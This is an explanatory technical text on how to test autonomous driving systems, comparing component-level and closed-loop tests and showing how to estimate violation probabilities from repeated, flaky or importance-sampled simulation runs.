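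This is one of the few comparisons that involve full-size vehicles, and the agreement is encouraging, but it covers only six versions. By a standard approximation, a correlation of this size from six points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.24 and 0.99. Also, developers can use a correct ranking to choose between versions, but not to determine whether any version meets its requirement. If every version slowed down too late three times as often in the simulator as on the road, the ranking would be the same, but many of the individual verdicts would be wrong.

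A generated video also makes it less obvious what the trace should contain. In Xiaomi's training simulator, software keeps a list of the car's and obstacles' positions and calculates collisions from it, while the world model draws images to match. If the world model draws the vehicle in front a metre too far away, the detector will react to the picture, but the verdict will depend on the listed position. The car may then brake late and violate the 1.5 m rule because of a drawing error. To keep the images consistent with the scene, Xiaomi's researchers reconstruct the scene in 3D from real camera recordings and give the world model a rendering of the reconstruction as a guide. A tester could check the remaining error by comparing the distance in the generated images with the distance between the listed positions at each step.

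## Why a component's errors do not show whether the system is unsafe

Running a whole car takes a long time, even in a simulator. Counting how often the obstacle detector is wrong on a saved set of labelled camera images is much quicker. This is component-level testing, also known as offline or open-loop testing, and the component's outputs do not affect its later inputs. In system-level testing, also known as online or closed-loop testing, the outputs steer or brake the car and so change what its camera sees next. Sharifi and colleagues say that only running the system can determine a violation. If testers could reliably tell from component-level scores which cars violate their safety requirements, that claim would be wrong, and they could skip most system-level runs.

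### How an error grows, disappears or does harm

Suppose a learned steering network drives a car along a straight lane at 10 m/s. Let $y_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, in metres, at each tenth of a second. The network has a slight bias that moves the car sideways by $b$ metres per step. It also steers back towards the centre, which removes a fraction $k$ of the offset at each step:

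$$y_{t+1} = (1-k)\,y_t + b$$

The offset settles at $b/k$. With $b = 0.01$, which means driving about 0.6° off course, and $k = 0.05$, the car ends up 0.2 m from the centre and stays in its lane. With the same $b$ and $k = 0.005$, the car is 1 m from the centre after about 14 seconds and ends up 2 m from it.

A component-level test would give both networks the same score if a careful driver made the recording, because the recorded car is always near the centre. Its images reveal $b$ but contain no offset for the network to correct. A tester who also knew $k$ could calculate the final offset without driving the car. But a real network's response varies from image to image and may get worse as the car drifts. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a learned driving system that departs from expert behaviour may reach situations rare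 in its training data, causing its errors to compound.

The direction of the errors matters too. If the error in the example changed sign at every step, its average size would be the same, but the car would wobble by only about a centimetre. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between random errors, which a car can often survive, and a steady bias in one direction, which eventually causes a crash.

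Other components can hide one component's error or make it worse. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated car whose planner receives an object only after the tracking software has followed it for four consecutive frames. A false detection that lasts three frames therefore has no effect. But if the tracking software restarts its count after every miss, the planner never receives a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every fourth frame, even though the detector finds that pedestrian 75% of the time. The tracking software also estimates an object's speed from its last two positions. At 20 frames per second, an error of 0.2 m in one position changes the estimated speed by 4 m/s, so a parked car may appear to be moving.

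The harm from an error also depends on the scenario. The 1.1-second detection lapse caused a violation when the gap was short but was harmless when the gap was longer. Standard detection scores count a missed vehicle the same at any distance. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes scoring each detection error by how much it changes the planner's output. In its experiments, people with no expertise agreed with this score significantly more often than with existing ones. This score accounts for the scenario, but not for how the error would change the next image.

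### Steering networks that scored well and drove badly

Codevilla and colleagues were among the first to measure how well component-level scores predict driving. They trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator, compared each network's steering with an expert's on recorded images, and then had each network drive 25 trips. In an unfamiliar town, the correlation between the average squared steering error and the share of completed trips had an absolute value of only 0.39. They had excluded the half of the networks with the largest errors, which tends to weaken a correlation. Even so, of two networks with similar errors on the recordings, one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them.

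The correlation rose to 0.54 with recordings in which the expert had to recover from deliberate steering disturbances. Adding images from two side cameras, which face 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77. These images resemble what a car would see after turning away from its path, so they test how a network corrects its course. In the simplified model, they contain information about $k$ as well as $b$. Adding up each network's errors over several steps did not help, perhaps because the images still came from the expert's drive.

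Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared verdicts scenario by scenario. They took three publicly available networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which steer a car from camera images. They described driving scenarios by 32 attributes, such as the road type, the weather and the car's speed, and chose 90 scenarios that between them covered every pair of attribute values. They tested each network in each scenario in two ways:

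- For the component-level test, the simulator produced images of the drive, each labelled with the correct steering angle. A network passed if its average error was below 2.5°.
- For the system-level test, the network steered the simulated car. It passed if the car always stayed within about 1 m of the centre of its lane.

The networks had been trained on real images, so their errors in simulation might have come from unfamiliar graphics. To check this, Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated sequences with real ones that had similar steering angles. For Autumn and Komanda, the average errors on real and simulated images were within 2.5° of each other in more than 95% of the 92 pairs. The same was true of only 66% of the pairs for Chauffeur, which did worse on simulated images.

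The two tests disagreed in 45.5% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda.

| | Passed the component-level test | Failed the component-level test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stayed within about 1 m of the lane centre | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Car strayed further | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 37 | 90 |

Across the three networks, the tests disagreed 152 times. In 150 of these cases, the network passed the component-level test but the car strayed too far. The other two cases were close to both thresholds. Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car stayed within the limit in those two only because the road was short.

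A car can stray even when its network passes the component-level test on recorded images. One explanation is that small errors accumulate. In one scenario, a network's error was below 1° on every recorded image, yet the car it steered ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. False alarms were rare, partly because the cars failed so often. Autumn kept the car within the limit in only 14 of 90 scenarios, so the test had few chances to raise a false alarm. The test was still somewhat informative, since Autumn's car strayed in 36 of the 37 scenarios that the network failed on recorded images, compared with 40 of the 53 that it passed.

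The choice of thresholds also affects the count. Ul Haq and colleagues based the 2.5° limit on a car that travels 22.5 m in 2.7 seconds, at 30 km/h. If the car points 2.5° off course the whole way, it ends up about 1 m to the side. But a steering error keeps turning the car. If 2.5° is the angle of the front wheels, holding that error for 2.7 seconds would take a typical car about 4 m to the side, so the limit may have been too high. They report that halving the limit changed the numbers but not the conclusion that component-level test results are too optimistic.

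### Looking for conditions in which the tests agree

If the two tests agreed on, say, straight roads in dry weather, testers could use the faster test there and run simulations only for other conditions. Ul Haq and colleagues searched for conditions where the tests agree. They used one algorithm to select the attributes most closely related to agreement and another to turn them into rules. They ran new scenarios that fitted each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. Including the earlier experiments, this took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

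The best rule for predicting agreement, which applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement alongside, was right 71% of the time. A tester who relied on it would get the wrong verdict in almost three scenarios out of ten. One rule for predicting disagreement was much more accurate, as Autumn's two results differed 95% of the time on curved roads. But for Chauffeur, curved roads predicted agreement, with 55% accuracy, because it steered badly on curves in both kinds of test.

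Ul Haq and colleagues attribute these differences to the networks' designs and training. Komanda uses the whole image, and its rules concern weather and buildings. The other two use only the lower part, and most of their rules concern the road. More generally, the attributes describe the scenario, but the outcome also depends on how a network responds once the car has drifted. The search covered a small part of the possible combinations, so a better rule may exist, but a tester would probably have to repeat the search for each network.

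### Scoring the moments before a failure

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) replicated an earlier version of the study by Ul Haq and colleagues and reached a different conclusion about how visible the errors are. It found several weaknesses in the original comparison. The component-level score was an average over the whole drive, so a serious error in one bend could be masked by hundreds of good predictions on straight road. The recorded images also came from a car driven by an autopilot with perfect information. That car followed a different path from the car driven by the network, so the two tests used different images, particularly near a failure.

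Stocco and colleagues scored only the images from just before each failure. For each image's correct steering angle, they used the label of the most similar-looking image in the training data. With these changes, component-level and system-level failures agreed well, both in a simulator and for a small radio-controlled car. In most sequences that led to a failure, they could see the errors building up.

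The replication is a substantial correction. It shows that when a network drives off the road, its errors are usually not negligible, and that some of the earlier disagreement came from averaging and poor labels. But a tester still has to run the system to learn when it fails and to collect the images from just before each failure. Component-level scores are therefore more useful for explaining a violation than for predicting one.

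### Altered sensor data in a real car

Most of these experiments took place in simulators. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) used a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street with a 30 km/h limit. The street was 450 m long and had three curves, no lane markings, and parked vehicles partly blocking the lane. They tested an end-to-end system, which steered from camera images, and a modular one, which detected obstacles with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances.

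The researchers prepared 72 perturbations, which are controlled changes to sensor data such as blur, artificial rain or missing laser points. They first applied each one to a two-minute recording and measured how much the outputs changed. They used the squared change in steering for the camera system, and the share of the original detections that remained and how far the detected objects moved for the LiDAR system. They then applied the perturbations to live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h. They started with the strongest version of each and tried weaker ones only after a failure. They left out perturbations that their computer could not apply fast enough.

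The change in steering on the recording had a correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the street. None of the five camera perturbations that changed the steering most on the recording was among the five with the highest failure rates. For LiDAR, the failure rate had a correlation of 0.40 with lost detections and 0.19 with position errors, and the correlation with position errors was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

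Individual perturbations show how misleading the recording could be:

| Change to the sensor data | Effect on the recording | Result on the street, at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter, which emphasises edges | Average squared steering change of 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Camera: artificial raindrops | Average squared steering change of 0.80 | Completed the route |
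| LiDAR: impulse noise | 96% of detections survived | Collision |
| LiDAR: random removal of points | 74% of detections survived | Completed the route |

The LiDAR results probably reflect how the planner responds to intermittent detections. On average, the system still detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m in the runs it completed. But Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish from the detector's output and reappear a few frames later. They suggest that even a brief gap may cause a collision, and that repeated gaps may prevent the planner from settling on a stable path. The average detection rate does not show whether the misses are scattered or clustered at a critical moment.

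These correlations may understate the true relationship. The results table gives only one outcome for each perturbation at each strength, and a repeat of the same drive might have ended differently. The recording measured how far the outputs changed, and a changed output is not always worse. The experiment also covers only one car on one street, where the steering network had been trained.

A successful run with altered images did not reliably predict success in real weather. The camera system completed its route with the strongest artificial raindrops, but failed in all three runs with real raindrops on a slightly longer route. After Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the network with many kinds of altered images, it completed all 12 runs with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare or a wet road, compared with one of the 12 for the original network.

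### Evidence that component scores do predict driving

Schreier and colleagues found much better agreement between detector accuracy and driving outcomes in a test close to the running example. They put each of 16 LiDAR obstacle detectors into the same simulated car and drove it along 36 busy routes in CARLA. Mean average precision had a correlation of about 0.8 with the driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90. A version that gave more weight to nearby objects reached 0.955, which fits the argument that how much harm an error does depends on where it occurs.

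Other scores measured how far the detector's errors changed the planned path. These predicted driving less well, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.78, even though they took more account of the rest of the system.

Schreier and colleagues tested eight detector designs, each halfway through training and at the end, and kept every other part of the car the same. This made differences in detector quality easier to see in the results. More importantly, they calculated each detector's score from data recorded during its own test drives, so it was scored on situations that its own errors had helped to create. A tester who scored the same detectors on another car's recordings might find a weaker relationship between detection scores and driving performance, as Codevilla and colleagues did when their recordings lacked off-course views.

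Benchmark designers have tried to make tests on recordings more like driving. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used example. A driving system receives recorded sensor data and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The system gets no new images along the way, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the original version as open-loop evaluation. The score for each plan is

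$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12},$$

where NC records whether the car avoids causing a collision, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time to a possible collision, C its comfort and EP its progress. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a plan that causes a crash can score zero.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight driving systems on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA on which the system drives for itself. The rank correlation between the two, which compares only the order of the systems, was 0.90. This is a large improvement on an older measure, the distance between a planned path and the one a human drove, which had no significant relationship with driving performance across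 seven systems. The paper also cites an experiment in which a simple network achieved leading scores of the older kind using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

NAVSIM's collision measure, the one most relevant to safety, had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive score, compared with 0.83 for the progress measure. Seven of the eight systems scored between 97.8% and 98.6% for avoiding collisions, so the measure barely distinguished them. With only eight systems, a correlation of 0.45 is also consistent with no relationship. The Bench2Drive score rewards completing the route as well as avoiding crashes, so neither correlation measures how well NAVSIM predicts collisions.

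SafeDrive had the best collision measure, 99.5%, but came fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the benchmark version they used reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the score. Excessive caution may still have stopped the car from finishing some routes, but the published totals do not show whether it did.

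The length of the test also matters. In *NAVSIM*, agreement with simulated driving improved when the researchers shortened the drives from 15 seconds to four, closer to the length of the plan, as one would expect if errors build up over time. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore adds a second stage, in which the system also plans from artificial views that depend on where its first plan led. The results correlated strongly with those of simulated driving. Like the side cameras that Codevilla and colleagues used, this method shows the system situations that the recorded driver never entered.

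### Ranking systems and judging one system

The high and low correlations are easier to reconcile once one looks at what each study compared.

| Study | What each data point represents | Correlation between the two kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Ul Haq and colleagues | One scenario, with one network | Below 0.5 for all three networks |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | One perturbation at one strength | 0.56 for camera; 0.40 and 0.19 for LiDAR |
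| Codevilla and colleagues | One steering network at one stage of training | 0.39 to 0.77, depending on the recordings |
| Schreier and colleagues | One detector, averaged over 36 routes | About 0.8 for driving score; 0.90 for collisions |
| Wang and colleagues | One driving system, averaged over a benchmark | 0.90 for the overall score; 0.45 for the collision measure |

The strongest results come from comparing averages for different systems. Averaging removes much of the effect of any particular scenario, so the results mostly reflect the system's general quality, which influences both kinds of test. A better detector will usually produce better driving over many routes, but its score on one recorded scene may not show whether the car can handle that scene, which is what Ul Haq and colleagues examined. The studies also used different systems and measures of correlation, so averaging probably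 doesn't explain the whole difference.

A safety requirement does not allow averaging across routes, because good driving on 35 routes does not cancel a violation on the 36th. An average score also barely changes when a detector misses one vehicle for one second, because that second contributes only a few of many thousands of images.

A ranking also does not set a threshold for safety. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, WoTE and SparseDriveV2 both scored 98.5% on NAVSIM's collision measure, so no pass mark on that measure could separate them. On Bench2Drive, however, WoTE completed 31% of the routes without an infraction and SparseDriveV2 completed 70%. SparseDriveV2 performed best of the eight systems on Bench2Drive, but it still failed on three routes out of ten. Bench2Drive deliberately uses difficult situations, so these are not failure rates for ordinary roads, but they show that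 a high rank is little evidence that a system meets a requirement.

### What component-level tests are good for

Component-level tests work well for rejecting a poor component early. In the experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues, the three networks failed the component-level test 76 times, and the car also strayed too far in 74 of those cases. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the cars strayed too far in 83% of all runs, but a developer would still have had good reason to fix the network before running a simulation.

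The tests are also useful for choosing between versions of a component when the rest of the car stays the same. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the detection scores for one detector, and three days to drive it along all the routes. For 16 detectors, that is about an hour versus 48 days on one machine. A developer could use the scores to select three or four detectors and drive only those. Selecting by score is riskier when the detectors have different designs. Wang and colleagues cite research at the self-driving car company Waymo that found a regular relationship between errors on recordings and failures in simulated driving within one family of networks, but not across families.

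Some components are not part of the control loop. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of a network that only warns the driver. They consider component-level testing sufficient for it because its errors do not steer the car. That seems right for judging whether each warning is correct. But if the requirement is that the driver avoids a collision, testers also need to know how the driver responds to false and missed warnings, because the driver is then part of the loop.

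Component scores also provide part of the evidence in an AMLAS safety argument. Recordings that include off-course views, nearby obstacles and detections that appear and disappear between frames would support the link between the score and the car's behaviour better than another thousand images of well-centred driving.

After a violation, a component-level test can help find the cause. If the example car comes within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front, a tester can rerun the detector on the images from the few seconds before. If the detector missed the vehicle, the developers know which images to study. If it found the vehicle in every frame, they should look at the tracker, the planner and the brakes.

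## Estimating the probability of violation when repeated runs disagree

After a violation, a tester will usually repeat the run to study it, and the repeat may pass even though the scenario and the car's software are the same. One run is therefore not enough to determine what happens in that scenario. The tester has to estimate how often the car violates its requirement, both in that scenario and across the whole operational design domain (ODD).

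### Why the same scenario can end differently

In the earlier example of two cars 12 m apart, a detection lapse of 1.1 seconds violates the 1.5 m rule, but a lapse of 1.0 seconds leaves a gap of 2 m, which satisfies it. If the camera takes ten images a second, the difference is one missed image. Neural networks make such differences likely, because a tiny change in an image can push the detector's confidence below the level at which it reports an object. Sharifi and colleagues say they work with probabilities because of this behaviour and because pedestrians in CARLA move randomly.

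Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin explain in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that simulated drivers may choose their actions at random because real drivers are unpredictable. A tester can repeat those choices by fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates them. Other variation is unintended and harder to control. A simulator may render images and calculate vehicle movements in parallel, in an order that changes from run to run, and rounding errors can grow during a run. If the simulator schedules tasks by the computer's clock instead of simulated time, a slower computer can also produce a different run.

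Osikowicz and colleagues compared recordings of repeated runs to find where they first differed. In 217 of 220 CARLA scenarios, the difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that it came from how the simulator set up the scene. One motorway scenario had six different outcomes in ten runs. In some runs, another car pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe collision. In others, it stayed further back, and the collision was mild enough for the tested car to continue.

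The driving software can also add variation. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but messages from the other modules arrive at slightly different times in each run, so the planner works from different information. Some systems are random by design. One of the robots in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) has a learned controller that turns random noise into arm movements, so its runs would vary even in a perfectly repeatable simulator.

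### How often the verdict changes

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving system, including Pylot in CARLA, which Sharifi and colleagues also used. The table compares some of these results with the two newer studies.

| Study | Scenarios | Runs of each | Scenarios whose result changed |
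|---|---|---|---|
| Osikowicz and colleagues | 220 short routes in CARLA | 10 | 96 (43.6%) |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | 1,000 generated roads in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator | 10 | 3 (0.3%) |
| Huai and colleagues | 658 Apollo scenarios that ended in a collision the first time | 10 | 187 (28.4%) |
| Amini and colleagues | 1,000 tests of Pylot in CARLA, judged on distance to other vehicles | 10 | 64 (6.4%) |
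| Amini and colleagues | 1,000 tests of the BeamNG simulator's own driver, judged on the same distance | 10 | 744 (74.4%) |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Osikowicz and colleagues counted a result as changed if the number of violations of any requirement changed, so one collision in one run and two in the next counted as a change. They also counted driving too slowly as a violation, and it varied more than any other. The share of CARLA scenarios that switched between meeting and violating a distance rule was therefore probably lower than 43.6%. However, collisions with other vehicles varied second most, so disagreement between runs does affect safety verdicts.

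Huai and colleagues started from scenarios in which the first run had ended in a collision, so their count leaves out any scenario that passed the first time but would have failed on a later run. Such scenarios may be common. Amini and colleagues found that 19 of 1,000 Pylot tests violated the distance requirement when each test was run once, and 66 did when each was run ten times. The pedestrians in these tests stood still, so random pedestrian movements cannot explain the difference.

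Deleting faulty simulations is unlikely to resolve most disagreements between runs. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 tests with varying results, and only one contained something physically impossible, a street that disappeared. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) excluded every test whose verdict changed, 1% to 5% of the total, from its dataset. Doing the same for a safety estimate would be a mistake, because it would remove scenarios in which the car sometimes violates its requirement.

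Developers can still make a particular failure repeatable to study it. Huai and colleagues recorded the messages that Apollo's planner received and replayed them, which reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 cases. Valle and colleagues cut failing tests down to the part that caused the failure, and the shorter tests often failed more reliably than the originals. Both methods help explain a violation, but neither gives its probability in the original scenario.

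### The probability for a scenario, a region and an ODD

When runs of the same scenario can differ, the margin is a random quantity. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) treats it this way for a car at a simulated intersection. The smallest distance to another vehicle depends on where both vehicles start and on errors in what the car observes, and the other driver also behaves partly at random. For a given version of the car, the probability of violation in one scenario $u$ is

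$$p(u) = P(\text{margin} < 0 \mid u).$$

A tester can estimate it by running the same scenario many times and counting the violations.

Sharifi and colleagues define the probability of violation for a group of similar inputs. Each input $x$ combines a scenario with a sequence of detector outputs. The distance between two inputs ranges from 0 to 1 and is the average of two numbers: the share of categorical attributes, such as the weather, that differ, and the average difference in the numerical values as a fraction of their ranges. If one categorical attribute in four differs and the numerical values differ on average by 5% of their ranges, the distance is $(0.25 + 0.05)/2 = 0.15$. The neighbourhood of $x$ contains every input within a chosen distance $\delta$, and $p_{x,\delta}$ is the proportion of those inputs that lead to a violation.

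A region is $p_{th}$-unsafe if the proportion of unsafe inputs in it exceeds a threshold $p_{th}$. For example, an input drawn at random from a 5%-unsafe region has a more than 5% chance of leading to a violation. An expert in the application has to choose the threshold.

This definition classes each input as either safe or unsafe, although the same input can cause a violation in one run and not in another. Sharifi and colleagues' software also simulates each distinct input only once. If it finds violations for 15% of the inputs in a neighbourhood, every input there might cause a violation 15% of the time, or 15% of the inputs might cause one every time. Developers would respond differently to these two cases, because only in the second could they find something about the failing inputs that explains the violations. They could tell which case they had by repeating some of the runs.

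For the whole ODD, the probability also depends on exposure, which is how often each scenario occurs in actual use. If $w(u)$ is the share of runs that take place in scenario $u$, the overall probability of violation is

$$p_{\text{ODD}} = \sum_u w(u)\,p(u).$$

Probabilistic ODD models such as Wiesbrock's are meant to supply the weights $w(u)$. A neighbourhood proportion is unweighted, so a region that is 5% unsafe may contribute almost nothing to the overall probability if the car rarely enters it.

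### How much 20 runs can show

Suppose a tester runs the example scenario 20 times and the car violates its requirement three times. The estimate is 15%, but three violations could easily have been one or six. Sharifi and colleagues express this uncertainty with the Wilson interval. For an estimate $\hat p$ from $n$ runs, its limits are

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right),$$

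where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.15$ and $n = 20$, $z^2/n$ is 0.192. The middle of the interval is $(0.15 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.206$, and its half-width is $1.96 \times 0.0937/1.192 = 0.154$. The interval therefore runs from about 5% to 36%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true probability about 95% of the time, provided the runs are independent.

If 3 of 20 runs end in a violation, the estimated probability of violation is 15%, but the tester cannot tell whether the true probability is above or below a threshold of 10%. Thirty violations in 200 runs would give the same estimate with an interval of about 11% to 21%, which lies entirely above the threshold. At five minutes per run, 20 runs take less than two hours and 200 runs take about 17 hours.

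Actual tests leave similar uncertainty. Huai and colleagues describe an Apollo scenario in which the car sometimes turned left from the wrong lane and hit another vehicle. It collided in 4 of 20 runs, so the estimated probability of a collision is 20%, with an interval of about 8% to 42%.

Sharifi and colleagues assume that the inputs tested in a neighbourhood are independent, but a search algorithm chooses those inputs partly based on the results of earlier runs. If it samples mostly from one part of a neighbourhood, the interval estimated for the probability of violation may be narrow and still wrong for the neighbourhood as a whole.

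### When every run passes

If the probability of violation is $p$, the chance that a car passes all $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Ten clean runs are weak evidence of safety, because a car that violates its requirement a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 1 time in 18.

To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%, a tester needs enough clean runs that a car with a probability of 1% would pass them all less than 5% of the time:

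$$0.99^n < 0.05, \qquad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

That requires 299 runs, or about 25 hours on one machine. As a rule of thumb, $n$ runs without a violation support an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the probability of violation.

A single violation invalidates this result. A tester could instead plan to allow one violation, but would then need 473 runs. This allowance has to be set before testing starts, because extending the test after each disappointing result gives an unsafe car extra chances to pass. A safe car can also fail the test. If its true probability of violation is 0.1%, ten times better than the target, it still has about a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 runs.

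Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths in 2016. Their comparison was with human drivers in the United States, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces. The number of miles without a death that would show a lower rate with 95% confidence is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

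A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover this distance, but 10,000 cars would need six weeks, according to Kalra (2016), *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the rate for human-driven cars, that means 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the fleet of 100. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

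The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, so developers who change the software during those 12 years cannot simply add the old miles to the new ones. They could learn more quickly from less serious events. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show a lower crash rate, and 100 cars could drive that in about a month. But a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if the car's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers.

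### Estimating rare violations with fewer runs

In simulation, a tester can choose which scenarios to run, which can greatly shorten the wait for a violation. Suppose the car in front brakes extremely hard in one run in 10,000, and the example car violates its requirement in a fifth of those runs and in no others. The overall probability of a violation is then one in 50,000. A tester who drew scenarios at their real frequencies would need about 174 days of simulation, on average, to see one violation.

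With importance sampling, the tester makes the dangerous scenarios more common and then corrects for having done so. If $q(u)$ is the frequency with which the tester draws scenario $u$, each violation counts as $w(u)/q(u)$:

$$\hat p_{\text{ODD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{violation}} \frac{w(u_i)}{q(u_i)}.$$

If half of 200 runs include the extreme braking, about 20 of them will end in a violation. Each violation counts as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimated probability of violation is $20 \times 0.0002/200 = 0.00002$, or one in 50,000. The 200 runs take about 17 hours.

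The Wilson interval does not apply to this estimate because violations can have different weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a bound on how far the estimate may be from the true probability, at a given level of confidence. The bound holds for a limited number of samples.

A violation rate from targeted runs is a poor estimate of the rate in actual use unless it is corrected for how the runs were chosen. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck while a simulated car cut in front of it. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. None of 2,000 ordinary runs ended in a collision, which suggests a collision probability below about 0.15% under their assumptions. They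 then used two methods that learn which errors cause collisions. One produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and the other in 3.1%. These percentages measure how well each method finds collisions, not the truck's collision rate.

The method with the higher percentage also tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly. A tester who built $q$ from that method's results might rarely sample the errors that cause other kinds of collision. The weighted estimate would then usually be too low, and the tester could not tell this from the results.

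Splitting methods approach rare violations through near misses. Li and colleagues describe one of them, subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For the smallest gap $d$ in a run, a tester might write

$$P(d<1.5)=P(d<6)\,P(d<3.5\mid d<6)\,P(d<2.2\mid d<3.5)\,P(d<1.5\mid d<2.2).$$

If each of the four factors is 10%, the probability of violation is one in 10,000. The tester first runs 500 scenarios drawn at their real frequencies and keeps the 50 with the smallest gaps. The tester then makes small changes to those 50 to produce 500 new scenarios with gaps below 6 m, using a rule for accepting or rejecting each change that keeps the scenarios' relative frequencies realistic. The tester repeats this for each smaller gap threshold. After about 2,000 runs, or a week of simulation, the last group contains around 50 violations. Direct sampling would need about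 500,000 runs to produce as many.

The 50 violations provide less evidence than 50 independent ones would, because many come from slightly altered copies of the same scenario. Splitting also depends on near misses that lead towards the violation. A car that waits when another vehicle is 30 m away but pulls out in front of one at 40 m may produce no such near misses. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners already use methods like these but find the large number of variables in a scenario a serious limitation.

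### When the assumptions are wrong

In the importance-sampling example, the frequency of extreme braking came from outside the simulation. If drivers actually brake that hard in one run in 1,000, the true probability of violation is ten times the estimate. Running more simulations would not correct this error, but it would make the tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

An estimate based on runs without violations also depends on the test conditions. The car in the earlier example has a violation rate of about 0.6% in a mostly dry city and 3.1% in a rainier one. If the test runs match the dry city's weather, the car has about a one-in-six chance of completing all 299 without a violation. That result would support the claim that its violation rate is below 1%, which is true in the dry city but false in the rainier one.

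Runs that are too similar make a test look larger than it is. Li and colleagues describe a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that were irrelevant to the tested car. If a car passed all 52, counting them as independent would put the upper limit on its violation probability at 5.6%. If the 48 added no information, the limit would be 53%. Li and colleagues also criticise researchers who report failure rates without evidence that those rates are statistically valid.

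Repeating scenarios creates a milder version of this problem. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking for changing verdicts with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours. In almost the same time, a tester could run 299 separate draws from the ODD, but the two tests measure different things. If the scenario fully determined the verdict, 300 runs across 30 scenarios without a violation would support an upper limit no lower than 9.5% on the probability of violation. Fixing the random seed can make the problem worse, because in a perfectly repeatable simulator the ten runs of each scenario would be identical. A fixed seed is useful for studying a failure, but estimating the failure's probability requires varying the seed.

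Errors within a run can also depend on one another. Warner and colleagues used the largest errors that a specification would allow, rather than errors measured on a real sensor. For a vehicle 50 m ahead, the typical error along the road was 2 m. They calculated the probability of the error at each time step separately. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as their results suggest. This may not hold if the real errors are smaller but last longer.

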